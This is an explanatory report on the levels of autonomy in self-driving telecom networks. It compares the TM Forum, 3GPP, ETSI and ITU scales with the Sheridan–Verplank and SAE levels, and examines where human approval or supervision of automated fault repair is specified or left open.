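# Levels of autonomy in self-driving telecom networks, and when people should approve or supervise what AI does

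## How a telecom network is run and what it means for it to run itself

The industry usually calls a self-driving telecom network an autonomous network. *Levels of autonomous network*, a specification from 3GPP, the main standards body for mobile communications, defines this as a telecommunication system that governs itself "with minimal to no human intervention". Operators describe their progress towards it in six levels, from Level 0, where people do all the work, to Level 5, where software does. The levels show which tasks software has taken over, but they don't specify whether an engineer must approve an action before it happens or only watch and step in when something goes wrong. An operator has to decide that separately.

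3GPP divides running a network into planning, deployment, maintenance and optimisation. Maintenance, especially fault repair, shows most clearly what the work consists of.

### The network and its operations centre

A mobile operator's network has several parts, or domains. Phones connect to the radio access network, which consists of base stations with antennas that each cover an area called a cell. The transport network carries traffic between the base stations and the rest of the network, through IP routers linked by optical fibre. The core identifies subscribers, sets up their calls and data sessions, and connects them to the internet and to other operators. Most calls cross all of these domains, so a fault in one often causes symptoms in another. For example, a base station that appears to have failed may be working, and the fault may be in the transport link that connects it to the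 core.

Staff monitor the network from a network operations centre, or NOC. Telecom Infra Project's *Network as a Service (NaaS) PlayBook*, a manual for companies that build networks for mobile operators to use, describes the usual division of labour. A first tier of staff monitors alarms, opens trouble tickets and fixes what it can remotely. Harder cases go to a second tier of specialists, usually with one team per domain, and the hardest go to the equipment vendor. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, a dispatch team sends technicians to the site. These teams can have a lot to monitor. The Nordic operator in IBM's *Staying connected* has tens of thousands of base stations and several hundred thousand monitored devices.

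An alarm is an automatic message that something has broken or gone outside its limits. Many alarms go off when a performance figure crosses a threshold. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) gives the example of an operator that allows at most 0.5 per cent of calls to drop in any ten minutes. A ticket is a record of a problem that stays open until somebody closes it. The example ticket in *Large Language Models for Telecom* (2023) lists the base station's identity, the alarm and its characteristics, and the times of the alarm and dispatch. The engineer adds how the problem ended.

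Engineers run the network through support systems and seldom touch the equipment. One system displays alarms, another tracks performance, and another stores and changes configurations. Each vendor also supplies management software for its own products. A configuration change alters a device's settings, such as the angle of an antenna or the limit on simultaneous connections. Telecom Infra Project puts such changes through a controlled process, which ends only when staff have updated the records, written an implementation report and closed the change ticket. Software can use these systems too, so a program with access to the configuration system can change a live network just as an engineer can.

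### One fault, from alarm to verified repair

A 5G cell can be working but slow. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues at Samsung's research arm work through a case of this kind in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026). A test vehicle recorded a download speed of 421 megabits per second on a stretch of road where the target was 600. In daily operation, an alarm would normally alert the NOC to this problem. However, according to *Implementation of Self-Organizing Network (SON) on Cellular Technology* (2020), monitoring software misses some failures, which are discovered only when customers complain.

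3GPP sorts the work that follows into five kinds of task, and the autonomy levels rest on them.

*Awareness* means collecting data about the network and cleaning it up enough to use. According to *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the equipment maker ZTE gathers performance figures at 15-minute intervals, configuration snapshots and fault logs from commercial networks. For the slow cell, the useful data are signal strength, the vehicle's speed and position, how many times it switched cells, and the antenna's settings.

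*Analysis* means working out what is wrong, or what is about to go wrong. Zhou and colleagues start with seven possible causes and rule out four with simple checks. The vehicle never went faster than 38 kilometres an hour, and speed counts as a cause only above 40. The cell had given it 177 resource blocks, the units of a cell's capacity, and fewer than 160 would be a shortage. The vehicle had switched cells only once. It had also stayed within 86 metres of the base station, so the cell was not reaching too far. The most likely remaining cause was the antenna, because it pointed downwards by 30 degrees mechanically and a further 9 digitally. The geometry supports this, since a beam angled down by 39 degrees from a height of 30 metres meets level ground about 37 metres away, well short of the vehicle's furthest point.

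*Decision* means choosing what to do. The beam has to be raised, but a higher beam reaches further into neighbouring cells and can interfere with them. The choice is how far to raise it and whether to change the digital or the mechanical angle. An engineer can change the digital angle with a command, while changing the mechanical angle generally needs a technician at the mast.

*Execution* means carrying out the decision, which includes turning "raise the beam" into commands that the equipment accepts. The repair sequence in 3GPP's *Fault Management* starts with detecting the fault, moves on to finding its cause and deciding on a repair, and ends with a test. Xiao and colleagues include a repair in their collection of cases only if figures such as users' data rates improve afterwards and no alarm for degraded performance goes off. If the cell is no faster, the engineer can restore the earlier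 settings, a step known as rollback, and look again. If a technician visited the site, Telecom Infra Project also asks for a written maintenance report.

*Intent handling* connects all this to what the operator wants. An intent states a desired result, such as "keep downloads in this cell above 600 megabits per second", but not the steps for reaching it, such as "raise the beam by ten degrees". The fault-management chapter of 3GPP's *Levels of autonomous network* gives the example of an intent to cut the response time for fault recovery to a certain value. Handling that intent starts with translating it into rules for filtering alarms, recognising faults and recovering from them, and ends with checking whether the network met the target.

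### Rules, recommendations and agents

People, software or both together can perform each of these tasks. The oldest kind of software follows fixed rules, such as running a set procedure when a particular alarm appears. In *The Self-Driving Network*, Kompella (2017), then a chief technology officer at the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, compared such rules with machine learning. In his view, rules are easy to predict and refine, but they are slow to write and hard to manage in large numbers. Machine learning picks up complex behaviour faster, but it can produce strange results, and it is hard to tell what it has learned.

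A machine-learning system finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify a fault or rank its likely causes. In many products, it only makes recommendations. The system described in Nokia's *One step closer to making the dream of autonomous alarm correlation*, which began as a pilot with Vodafone Germany, groups alarms that probably share a cause and proposes responses for engineers to accept or modify. Zhou and colleagues note that machine-learning systems usually give a label without showing how the evidence supports it, and often perform poorly on kinds of failure absent from their training data.

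An AI agent pursues a goal by planning several steps and calling tools along the way. It is now often built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Zhou and colleagues distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which has only what the user typed, by its ability to query a database, run a simulation or call another system. *From Automated to Autonomous* (2026) gives a small example from a mobile core. After an alert from the function that manages data sessions, an agent found that the limit on connections was 100, compared it with past cases, and identified 1,000 as the recommended value. For one type of fault in the same trial, the average time to repair was 86 per cent lower with the agent than with manual work, but this is little evidence of how often an agent would get an unfamiliar fault wrong.

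Operators expect agents to work with the older software rather than replace it. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, describes agents that use existing scripts, controllers and analytics as tools. In its example of a fault, a customer's ticket goes to a coordinating agent, which asks a radio agent for a diagnosis. The radio agent finds a cause but with limited confidence, so the coordinator also consults an agent for the core network and has to reconcile the two diagnoses if they disagree. Specialised programs still make radio adjustments on a timescale of ten milliseconds to a second, while the agents work on slower, more complex problems.

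How much freedom software has to act does not depend on how sophisticated it is. An operator can let a simple rule restart a base station without human approval, yet require a person to approve every setting change by a very capable agent.

### Open and closed loops

Engineers describe this freedom in terms of control loops. A loop monitors the network, analyses the data, decides on an action, executes it, and then monitors the result. ETSI's *Management Services for Communication Service Assurance; Requirements* (2020), the European edition of a 3GPP specification, distinguishes two forms. In an open loop, the software collects and analyses the data but an operator chooses the action, so the loop's speed depends on whether an operator is available and how quickly they react. In a closed loop, the software carries out every step itself, while people set its goal and limits and receive reports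 on its status.

Open and closed loops can use the same analysis. In 3GPP's *MDA in management loop*, an analytics report with recommended actions goes to a human operator if the loop is open and to another piece of software if it is closed. For the slow cell, an open loop would propose a new antenna angle and wait for the operator, while a closed loop would change the angle, measure the download speed and adjust again. 3GPP's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* allows an intent to supply the closed loop's goal.

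People can still intervene after a loop is closed. ETSI requires that someone be told when a closed loop cannot reach its goal within its limits, and the operator may then turn it back into an open loop. ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025) adds that the users of a loop should be able to see what it has changed, grade its actions and have them revoked without pausing the loop. The specification also covers problems that a single loop cannot detect. For example, one loop may add capacity to a base station to raise throughput while another removes it to save energy, and the setting can then switch back and forth indefinitely.

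Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop, override or undo what it does.

### Where the phrase came from and why operators want such networks

"Self-driving network" began as an equipment maker's slogan. Kompella dates his first presentation of the idea to March 2016, and his 2017 slides attach a trademark sign to it. He took the analogy from the driverless-car race that DARPA, the American defence research agency, held in 2004, when the first attempt failed. *The Self-Driving Network* (Kompella, 2016), an earlier set of slides, had already laid out the levels of car automation as steps towards full autonomy. He proposed a test for networking, with a prize still to be determined, which was to run a data centre for six months with no human intervention, even remote,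 and no loss of function. Juniper's chief executive, Rami Rahim, took up the theme in a keynote that The Register covered in October 2016 (*Self-driving networks will arrive before self-driving cars*).

The phrase then moved into research. Feamster and Rexford (2017), in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, cited a talk by Kompella and a workshop at Stanford, and gave the idea a stricter meaning. In their self-driving network, the task determines what the network measures, and the measurements feed directly into control. Control relies on learning from data about the whole system, because equations for individual protocols no longer capture how a real network behaves. They objected to the existing practice of putting the operator in the middle of the control loop, because it introduced uncertainty and possible error. An approval rule rests on the opposite premise, that the engineer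 is there to catch errors. The same engineer can do both, and much of the disagreement over autonomy is about whether engineers catch errors more often than they introduce them.

Telecom operators had practical reasons for interest, including the number of alarms. Nokia reports that Vodafone Germany's engineers faced between 10,000 and 300,000 a day. Most of these alarms share a cause with others. In a cloud-based network, software functions run on virtual machines, which run on physical servers, so a fault in one layer sets off alarms in several. TM Forum, the industry association that maintains the six levels, reports in *Agentic NOC*, an account of a trial project, that a single incident can generate thousands of alarms across the radio, transport and core domains. Engineers still match them up by hand before they join a conference call to agree on a fix.

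Older kinds of automation cannot handle this complexity either. The NGMN Alliance observes that operators built most of their automation for one domain at a time, so each domain can meet its own targets while the customer's service still falls short. New services add to the problem. In a TM Forum survey of 65 people at 37 service providers, reported in *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019), 42 per cent said automation was being driven by new services that need faster and more complicated responses than manual processes allow. Another 28 per cent wanted to change processes or settings more often than people can by hand.

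Rahim said 90 per cent of spending goes on "keeping the lights on". He was selling the remedy, as were most of the companies that publish such figures, so the number is better read as a sales argument than as a measurement. Slow repair is easier to measure. GSMA Foundry's *Faster Troubleshooting for Transport Networks*, which describes a project by China Mobile Zhejiang and ZTE, reports that resolving a transport fault manually often takes two to three hours. The TM Forum project reports early reductions of up to 60 per cent in average repair time, though this is a best case rather than a typical one. NGMN Alliance lists one safeguard, the human oversight required for major decisions, among the things that slow fault handling today.

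## The six levels, task by task

TM Forum's scale grades an operating process by whether people, software, or both perform each kind of task. Boasman-Patel and colleagues published the first version in May 2019. The table below gives the later version from TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide the association compiled with operators and equipment makers.

| | Level 0: manual | Level 1: assisted | Level 2: partial | Level 3: conditional | Level 4: high | Level 5: full |
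|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Person | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | Person | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | Person | Person | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | Person | Person | Person | Both | System | System |
| Intent | Person | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |
| Applicability | Not applicable | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | All scenarios |

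Software takes over tasks from the top of the table down. At Level 0 it helps with monitoring, but people make every change. At Level 1 it carries out repetitive steps that an engineer has set up, and it collects some of the data. At Level 2 it executes every change and helps with the diagnosis, while a person still chooses what to do. At Level 3 it collects all the data, and this is the only level where people and software share the decisions. At Level 4 the software makes the decisions itself, and people share only the handling of the intent with it. At Level 5 the software does every task.

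Boasman-Patel and colleagues also sketched how long an operator would need to restore a service at each level: weeks at Level 0, days at Level 1, hours at Level 2, minutes at Level 3 and seconds at Level 4. For Level 5 they wrote "Services never fail", so the list is best read as ambitions.

### How 3GPP's scale compares

3GPP defines its own version of the scale in specification TS 28.100. The Release 18 text, which ETSI published as *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), uses the same five kinds of task and labels each one "Human", "Human & System" or "System". Its labels match TM Forum's 2024 table in every cell.

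The 2019 table differs from both later tables in two cells. It gave awareness at Level 1 and analysis at Level 2 to people alone, whereas people and software now share them. An operator therefore needs slightly more automation to reach those two levels than it did in 2019. 3GPP drafted its levels in the years between and told TM Forum about the draft in March 2021 in its *Liaison statement* (2021), so the two bodies probably aligned their tables on purpose.

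TM Forum changed the descriptions of the levels more than the table cells. In 2019, Level 2 meant closed loops based on an AI model for certain units, and Level 3 meant closed loops that followed an intent. In the 2024 guide, Level 2 requires only fixed rules, Level 3 requires policies that engineers can reprogram, and AI modelling first appears at Level 4. A "Level 3" claim from 2019 can therefore describe different technology from one made in 2024, even though the decision row is the same in both tables.

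A cell marked "Human" can still involve software, because 3GPP counts a task as human if a person does it using management tools. An engineer who finds a fault with a dashboard and a search script has therefore done the analysis alone. The grade rises only when the software does part of the task itself.

### One fault at each level

3GPP divides fault management into eleven tasks, lettered A to K. Suppose an operator updates a base station's software overnight. An hour later the main processing board hangs, and the station's three cells go off the air. The operator's intent is to restore service within ten minutes of any such failure.

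The table below applies the tasks in the ETSI text to this invented fault. "Both" means the software follows rules people have given it or does only part of the task.

| Task | In this fault | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Turn the intent into rules | Translate "ten minutes" into rules for alarms, diagnosis and repair | Person | Person | Person | Person | Both |
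| B. Check the intent | Compare the length of the outage with ten minutes | Person | Person | Person | Person | Both |
| C. Collect data | Gather alarms, performance figures and settings | Person | Both | Both | System | System |
| D. Filter alarms | Remove the duplicates from the three cells | Person | Both | Both | System | System |
| E. Recognise the fault | Establish that something has really failed | Person | Person | Both | System | System |
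| F. Predict faults | Notice rising memory use before the board hangs | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |
| G. Classify and locate the fault | Identify a software fault in this base station | Person | Person | Both | System | System |
| H. Find the root cause | Trace the hang to the new software | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |
| I. Work out possible repairs | Restart the board, or go back to the old software | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |
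| J. Choose a repair | Go back to the old software | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |
| K. Carry out the repair | Load the old software and restart | Person | Both | System | System | System |

At Level 0 an engineer reads the alarms, sees that they all come from one site, checks the list of recent changes and loads the old software. At Level 1 software gathers some of the data and removes duplicate alarms. The engineer still diagnoses the fault, but can then start an automatic repair with a single instruction. 3GPP lists three kinds of repair at this level: resetting hardware or software, switching to backup hardware, and returning to earlier software (a rollback). Software can therefore perform a rollback at Level 1, but it has no part in judging whether a rollback is the right repair until Level 3.

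At Level 2 the software also recognises that the base station has failed and classifies the fault. The engineer has to link the failure to the update and decide what to do.

At Level 3 the software looks for the root cause, using rules that people have specified. For "certain network faults", which 3GPP does not list, it also works out the possible repairs and picks one. These faults could well include a hang soon after an update, because an engineer can easily write a rule to restore the old version if a base station fails within two hours of an update. If the board hung with no recent change, the software might have no rule to apply, and an engineer would choose the repair.

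At Level 4 the software does everything from collecting the data to restoring the old version. Engineers supply the ten-minute target and some rules for translating targets into instructions, and the software reports whether it met the target. At Level 5 it would also write the translation rules.

Software at the same level can have different tasks in different processes. In network optimisation, it starts contributing to root-cause analysis at Level 2, one level earlier than in fault management. A Level 2 system would therefore identify the antenna's angle as the cause of the slow cell whose antenna pointed too far down, and an engineer would choose a better angle. For the failed base station, a Level 2 system would stop before identifying the cause.

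3GPP also grades the deployment of new base stations. At Level 2 the software drafts a station's settings from an engineer's template. The engineer decides whether to use them and then tests the station, including whether two subscribers can call each other through it. At Level 3 the software takes part in that decision and runs the tests, following rules that people set for both.

3GPP's classification excludes physical repairs, such as replacing the board if it had burned out and the station had no backup. A network could therefore reach Level 5 for fault management while technicians still drove out to its sites. TM Forum, however, includes site work in its description of Level 4. It wants technicians to finish each job in a single visit, with an AI assistant instead of guidance from colleagues. At Level 5, it expects robots to make the visits, at least in principle.

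### What "select scenarios" means

The last row of TM Forum's table limits Levels 1 to 4 to "select scenarios". A scenario combines an operation flow with a network domain, such as fault management in the radio access network. The level therefore applies to a defined job rather than to the whole network, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out, though press releases often omit this.

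TM Forum lists eleven operation flows, including network planning, network change, fault management, complaint handling and energy efficiency. It also names six network domains as examples: radio access, fixed access, core, IP, optical transport and data centres. Pairing the flows with the domains gives up to 66 scenarios, although some flows, such as service marketing, do not belong to any one domain. An operator can have fault management in its radio network at Level 4 while engineers still decide on every change to its core, which would be Level 2. TM Forum's roadmap concentrates on 20 scenarios between 2025 and 2027 and leaves more complex ones until 2028 to 2030.

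A level may not cover everything inside its scenario either. At Level 3, software chooses repairs only for certain faults, and at Level 4 it takes part in handling intents only in certain cases. In June 2026, for example, the Australian wholesale network NBN Co gained a Level 4 validation for one service in its fixed wireless network, where the task was to deal with a weather condition that bends radio signals. Its supplier, Ericsson, said the system worked without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News recommends asking what falls outside the standard flow, how often that happens, and who is on duty when it does. These questions matter more for oversight than the level does, because automatic actions are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

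TM Forum's description of Level 4 refers to a complex environment that spans several domains, which is awkward because a scenario can be confined to one domain. 3GPP treats scope as a separate dimension. Software can be autonomous inside one piece of equipment, across one domain or across several, and 3GPP expects the last of these to be hardest because the domains have to coordinate. Two Level 4 fault management systems may therefore differ greatly in difficulty if one handles only radio faults and the other traces faults from the radio network into the transport network.

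At Level 5, software takes over the handling of intents, the last task it shares with people at Level 4, and it does so in every scenario. The table has no level for an operator that has reached Level 4 in every scenario but still shares this task with its software. The ETSI text describes the overall level as a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels of the individual scenarios and domains, but it includes no formula for combining them.

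### What a shared task leaves open

The most important gap in the scale for human oversight is in the cells marked "Both". 3GPP defines a "Human & System" task as one that people and the telecom system accomplish together. It then adds that the pattern of collaboration depends on the scenario and that the framework does not address it. At least four arrangements would fit the shared decision at Level 3:

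- An engineer writes a rule in advance, and the software applies it whenever the conditions match.
- The software decides about some kinds of fault and passes the others to an engineer.
- The software recommends a repair for an engineer to approve (human-in-the-loop).
- The software chooses a repair and carries it out under an engineer's supervision (human-on-the-loop).

3GPP's descriptions support the arrangements in which people set rules in advance and those in which people and the system handle different faults. At Level 3, the system performs part of the decision tasks using "human defined control information", meaning rules or policies. In fault management, it does this for certain faults. The Level 3 description does not mention approval or supervision.

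The ETSI text sets six technical requirements for fault management at Level 3. Authorised users must be able to specify the rules for finding causes, working out repairs and choosing between them. They must also be able to obtain the root cause, the recommended repair and any predicted faults. None of the six covers a way to approve or reject the recommended repair, or to make the software wait. Release 18 specifies no additional requirements for Level 4.

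Two operators can therefore both report Level 3 for the same job and run it very differently. When the base station fails, one operator's system waits for an engineer to approve the rollback before loading the old software. The other operator's system finishes the repair before an engineer opens the alarm. The first operator risks a delayed repair if the engineer is absent or overloaded, while the second risks applying a wrong diagnosis to the live network because nobody checks it first.

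Even a cell marked "Person" does not guarantee that somebody looks at each action. TM Forum assigns Level 2 decisions to people, but it also describes closed loops running on specific units under fixed rules at that level. Both can be true only if writing a rule counts as making the decision. In that case, the engineer may have decided months before the rule is applied, and may never hear about the particular case.

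The cells marked "System" are clearer, because software that fully accomplishes the decision tasks leaves little room for a person to routinely approve each decision. In fault management, 3GPP still allows people to supervise the system's actions, as an option, even at Level 5. It also gives a decision that a person has reviewed priority over a conflicting decision by the system, at every level. But this rule does not require anyone to review a decision, or the software to wait for a review. If the software needs four seconds to restart a board, the engineer's authority over the restart is of little use unless something slows the software down or makes its action easy to reverse.

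### From Level 3 to Level 4

TM Forum calls the step from Level 3 to Level 4 a significant leap. It says that at Level 3 machines help people make decisions but still rely on human oversight, while Level 4 brings "true autonomous decision-making". TM Forum also used that phrase in a March 2026 report, which is quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

The end of human approval cannot be what separates Level 3 from Level 4 in every case, although the above, taken alone, suggests that it is. TM Forum's definition of Level 3 also has the system managing some domains in a closed loop, where nobody has to approve each action, under policies that engineers can reprogram. 3GPP likewise expects a Level 3 system to be able to run a closed loop using rules that people have defined.

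A better way to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4 is whether people or AI write the rules. According to TM Forum, an operator at Level 3 or below can achieve what its users want through policies and existing interfaces. At Level 4, AI generates the rules. In the failed base station example, an engineer wrote the two-hour rule that a Level 3 system applies. A Level 4 system could arrive at a similar rule after several failed updates, or work out the rollback afresh each time.

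This affects how well engineers can predict the software. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from a group that works on running networks without manual intervention, describes automation as working within circumstances its designers foresaw, with predictable outcomes, and autonomy as able to adapt to new circumstances but less predictable.

In the study's example, a customer complains that a video keeps stuttering. An ordinary closed loop can find the cause and respond as designed if a performance figure has crossed its limit, but it cannot solve the problem if every figure looks normal. An autonomous system would reason about possible causes and then change how its own loop decides and acts. This is valuable when the reasoning is right, but the loop then behaves differently from the one the engineers tested.

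At Level 3, people control the software partly through the rules they write, even when nobody is watching it act. Engineers who wrote the rules have a fair idea of what the software may do next. At Level 4 they supply only an intent, so they are much less able to predict what it may do. This reduction in control, which the table does not show, strengthens the case for supervising the software or limiting what it may do.

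The intent itself is hard to get right. The ETSI study illustrates this with an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify where and how to sweep, what kinds of dirt to remove, or what the floor should look like afterwards. A network has many objectives, and someone has to specify how to balance them as conditions change. An intent to save energy, for example, needs a limit on how much speed customers may lose.

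In 3GPP's scheme, Level 5 software would translate an intent and check the result without help, but an operator or customer would still supply the intent. Some accounts overstate what Level 5 would add, including one in Telecoms Tech News, which writes that the system starts setting its own intents at Level 5.

### What operators want from Levels 4 and 5

In August 2026 the NGMN Alliance described a target state for Level 4 in three scenarios. It considers core networks to have generally reached Level 3 in fault management. At Level 4, agents would handle routine and complex faults from detection to verified repair, within policies set by people, who would deal only with exceptions. The Alliance calls this "ticket-less" operation, although one of its two examples begins with a customer's ticket.

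Its second scenario is service assurance, which means keeping a particular service, such as mobile payments in a crowded stadium, good enough for its users. Unlike fault management, it applies even when nothing has broken. Agents would continuously monitor the service's quality, diagnose any decline, coordinate a remedy between the radio and core networks, and check that the service had recovered.

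The last scenario is radio network optimisation, which engineers now often do in scheduled rounds. At Level 4, the software would adjust the network continuously, while people would set the policies and intents and handle exceptions. A coordinating agent would settle conflicts, for instance when faster service would use more energy.

Level 5 is more distant and much more speculative. The NGMN Alliance imagines software that discovers new kinds of faults, learns to repair them inside a digital twin (a model of the network), reprograms itself, and creates new agents for problems nobody foresaw. It adds that operators may still need a way to state how such a system should behave. The document gives no working example of these abilities.

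The NGMN Alliance's Level 4 allows people to stay involved in some decisions. In its fault-management scenario, the agents assess the risk of each repair before carrying it out. They execute some repairs automatically, while high-risk steps can have a human in the loop or on the loop. This is sensible, but it doesn't match the table, where software alone makes the decisions at Level 4. If an engineer must approve the restart of a core network function that serves a million customers, people and software share that decision, and on a strict reading the task belongs at Level 3.

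The document also conflicts with 3GPP on supervision. It suggests that operators first run software capable of Level 4 in a supervised mode, which it describes as "effectively L3", and give it more autonomy as trust grows. Under 3GPP's definition, supervision alone does not lower the level, since people may supervise fault management even at Level 5. The same supervised software could therefore count as Level 3 or Level 4, depending on which definition the operator uses.

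The research firm TeckNexus follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News. That is compatible with Level 4 as the NGMN Alliance describes it.

The NGMN Alliance regards the human role as a gap in the standards. The standards typically assume that people will have little to do once autonomy is high, and they give little guidance on how engineers should take over a problem that an agent cannot solve, or how they should check, override or adjust an agent's decisions while it is running. The Alliance warns that operators may otherwise devise their own solutions, leading to inconsistent safety practices.

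## Other scales of autonomy and what they add

In 1978, two engineers distinguished between a machine that acts if a person approves and one that acts unless a person objects. The telecom scale does not make this distinction. It also leaves out matters that other scales cover, such as who takes over when the software fails and whether an operator is ready to use the software.

### Ten ways to share a decision

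*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to vehicles that do part of the work themselves under a person's supervision. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

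The table paraphrases the ten levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The last column applies each level to the base station that hung after a software update.

| Level | What the computer does | The failed base station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An engineer works out the repair alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every possible repair |
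| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists a restart and a rollback |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the rollback |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | It waits for the engineer, then loads the old software |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It announces the rollback and starts after two minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It rolls back and sends a report |
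| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It rolls back and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It reports only the rollbacks it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It rolls back with no report and no way to stop it |

If the engineer is busy with another fault and doesn't answer, the three cells stay off the air at level 5, but at level 6 the rollback goes ahead whether or not anybody has checked the diagnosis. Level 5 is human-in-the-loop. Level 6 is a form of human-on-the-loop, and so is level 7 if the engineer can undo the rollback once the report arrives. From level 8 upwards, the engineer may not learn of the action in time to do anything about it.

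The telecom table is much coarser. A decision marked "Both" could fall anywhere from level 2 to 6, and one marked "System" anywhere from level 7 to 10. Two networks at TM Forum's Level 4 can therefore differ in whether the software reports what it has done.

The ten levels are also flawed because they put several different things on one scale. The lower levels differ in how much the computer proposes, the middle ones in whether it needs consent, and the upper ones in what it reports. An operator might reasonably want software that needs no consent but reports everything in detail, including the options it rejected, and level 7 only partly describes such software.

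### Grading each function separately

A single number also cannot describe a system that collects all its own data but leaves every decision to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the paper was meant to help them choose that degree. Its main criterion was how automation affects the people who work with the system, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria.

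These four functions correspond closely to awareness, analysis, decision and execution in the telecom table, which adds the handling of intents. The telecom scale is much less flexible, however, because it names only six of the 243 possible combinations of three labels across five tasks. One missing combination, in which software does all of the analysis and a person makes the decision, would suit a cautious operator very well. In the table, software does all of the analysis only at the levels where it also makes all of the decisions.

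Researchers disagree about how much such models help designers. Critics complained that the ten levels came without guidance on how to use them, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original report was never meant to give any. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, make a broader criticism. They agree with Kaber, another researcher, that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so that predictions don't match real-life observations. A network operations centre is a complex system, so the levels are useful for describing how people and automation share the work there, but a poor basis for predicting how well people will perform.

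A one-dimensional scale also wrongly implies that people must lose control as software gains it. A closed loop with tight limits, a full log and a quick way to undo each change may give engineers more control over their antennas than a queue of approval requests they have no time to read.

### From computer systems to cars

In the early 2000s, IBM defined five levels for the management of computer systems: basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic. It called the goal autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. At the managed level, tools bring system data together, and staff analyse it and act. At the predictive level, the system recommends actions, which staff approve and start. At the adaptive level, the system acts by itself while staff check the results against agreed service targets. At the autonomic level,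 staff mainly set business policies.

IBM's scale is clearer than TM Forum's about human approval, because approval defines IBM's predictive level. But on this scale, approval is a stage that operators are expected to move beyond. An operator that lets software restart base stations but deliberately requires approval for changes to the core network does not clearly fit any level.

The telecom levels draw more on the levels used for self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the first version of its standard J3016 in January 2014. It calls Levels 2 to 5 partial, conditional, high and full automation, and TM Forum uses the same four words. J3016 grades a feature by which parts of the driving it performs, who takes over if it fails, and where and in what conditions it can operate, known as its operational design domain (for example, motorways in dry weather).

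J3016 also defines the person's role. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the car handles its own failures within its operating domain, stopping somewhere safe if necessary. At Level 5 it can do this wherever a person could drive. The telecom scale has the level names but no such duty for the person, so an operator can claim Level 3 without specifying which engineer must be ready to take over, or how soon.

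ETSI's *ENI Definition of Categories for AI Application to Networks* (2019) reproduces the car levels and proposes replacing "driver in the loop" with "operator in the loop", but warns that the car example does not map strictly onto networks. J3016, the car scale, grades a feature rather than a whole car, much as TM Forum grades a scenario rather than a whole network. The comparison becomes harder to apply when many automated functions run at once.

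A car has one driver and one set of controls, and at any moment it is either inside or outside its operating domain, whereas a network has many control loops running at once. For radio optimisation alone, the NGMN Alliance describes loops that run within each layer of the management system and others that run across layers. Each loop may have a different level of autonomy, and the same few engineers may be responsible for all of them. Taking over is also harder than in a car, where the driver gains control of the whole vehicle. An engineer who takes over one loop has to work while the others continue to react, including to the engineer's own changes.

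The analogy also fails when something goes wrong. A car can usually pull over, but stopping a mobile core cuts off every customer it serves, including people trying to call an ambulance. The closest equivalent to pulling over is restoring an earlier configuration that worked, which the operator can do only if software can reverse the change.

### Rival scales within telecoms

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has its own scale in Recommendation Y.3173 (2020). It grades a network's "intelligence" from 0 to 5, based on whether people, the system or both perform each of five tasks: mapping demands, collecting data, analysing it, deciding and acting. The scale is close to the 3GPP table apart from the names. Y.3173 also requires that people be able to intervene in decisions at every level, and it gives their instructions the highest authority.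 Like 3GPP's similar rule, it doesn't require anyone to be watching.

ETSI's categories, also numbered 0 to 5, cover a wider range of factors, including how much the software understands, how well it adapts to change, and how people instruct it. Engineers specify how to make a change in the lower categories, but state only the result they want in Categories 4 and 5. ETSI's last step in the use of AI is a system that can create new goals, which goes beyond 3GPP's Level 5, where people still supply the intent.

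The ETSI report is most useful for its worked examples, such as traffic classification, which means identifying the application a stream of data belongs to so that the operator can, for example, prioritize video calls or spot an intrusion. At Category 3, the software offers several options and makes limited decisions, but operators make the final decision and trigger the action. At Category 4, the software may produce a complete solution, but people still decide whether to implement it. The software decides alone only at Category 5. ETSI therefore keeps human approval one level higher than TM Forum's table, where software makes the decisions at Level 4.

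In the same example, people at Category 4 also oversee the software itself. If its classifications get worse, a person decides whether to update the model, and the software then determines how to do it. The telecom levels include tasks for changing the network but none for changing the AI that runs it, even though one bad model update could affect thousands of later decisions.

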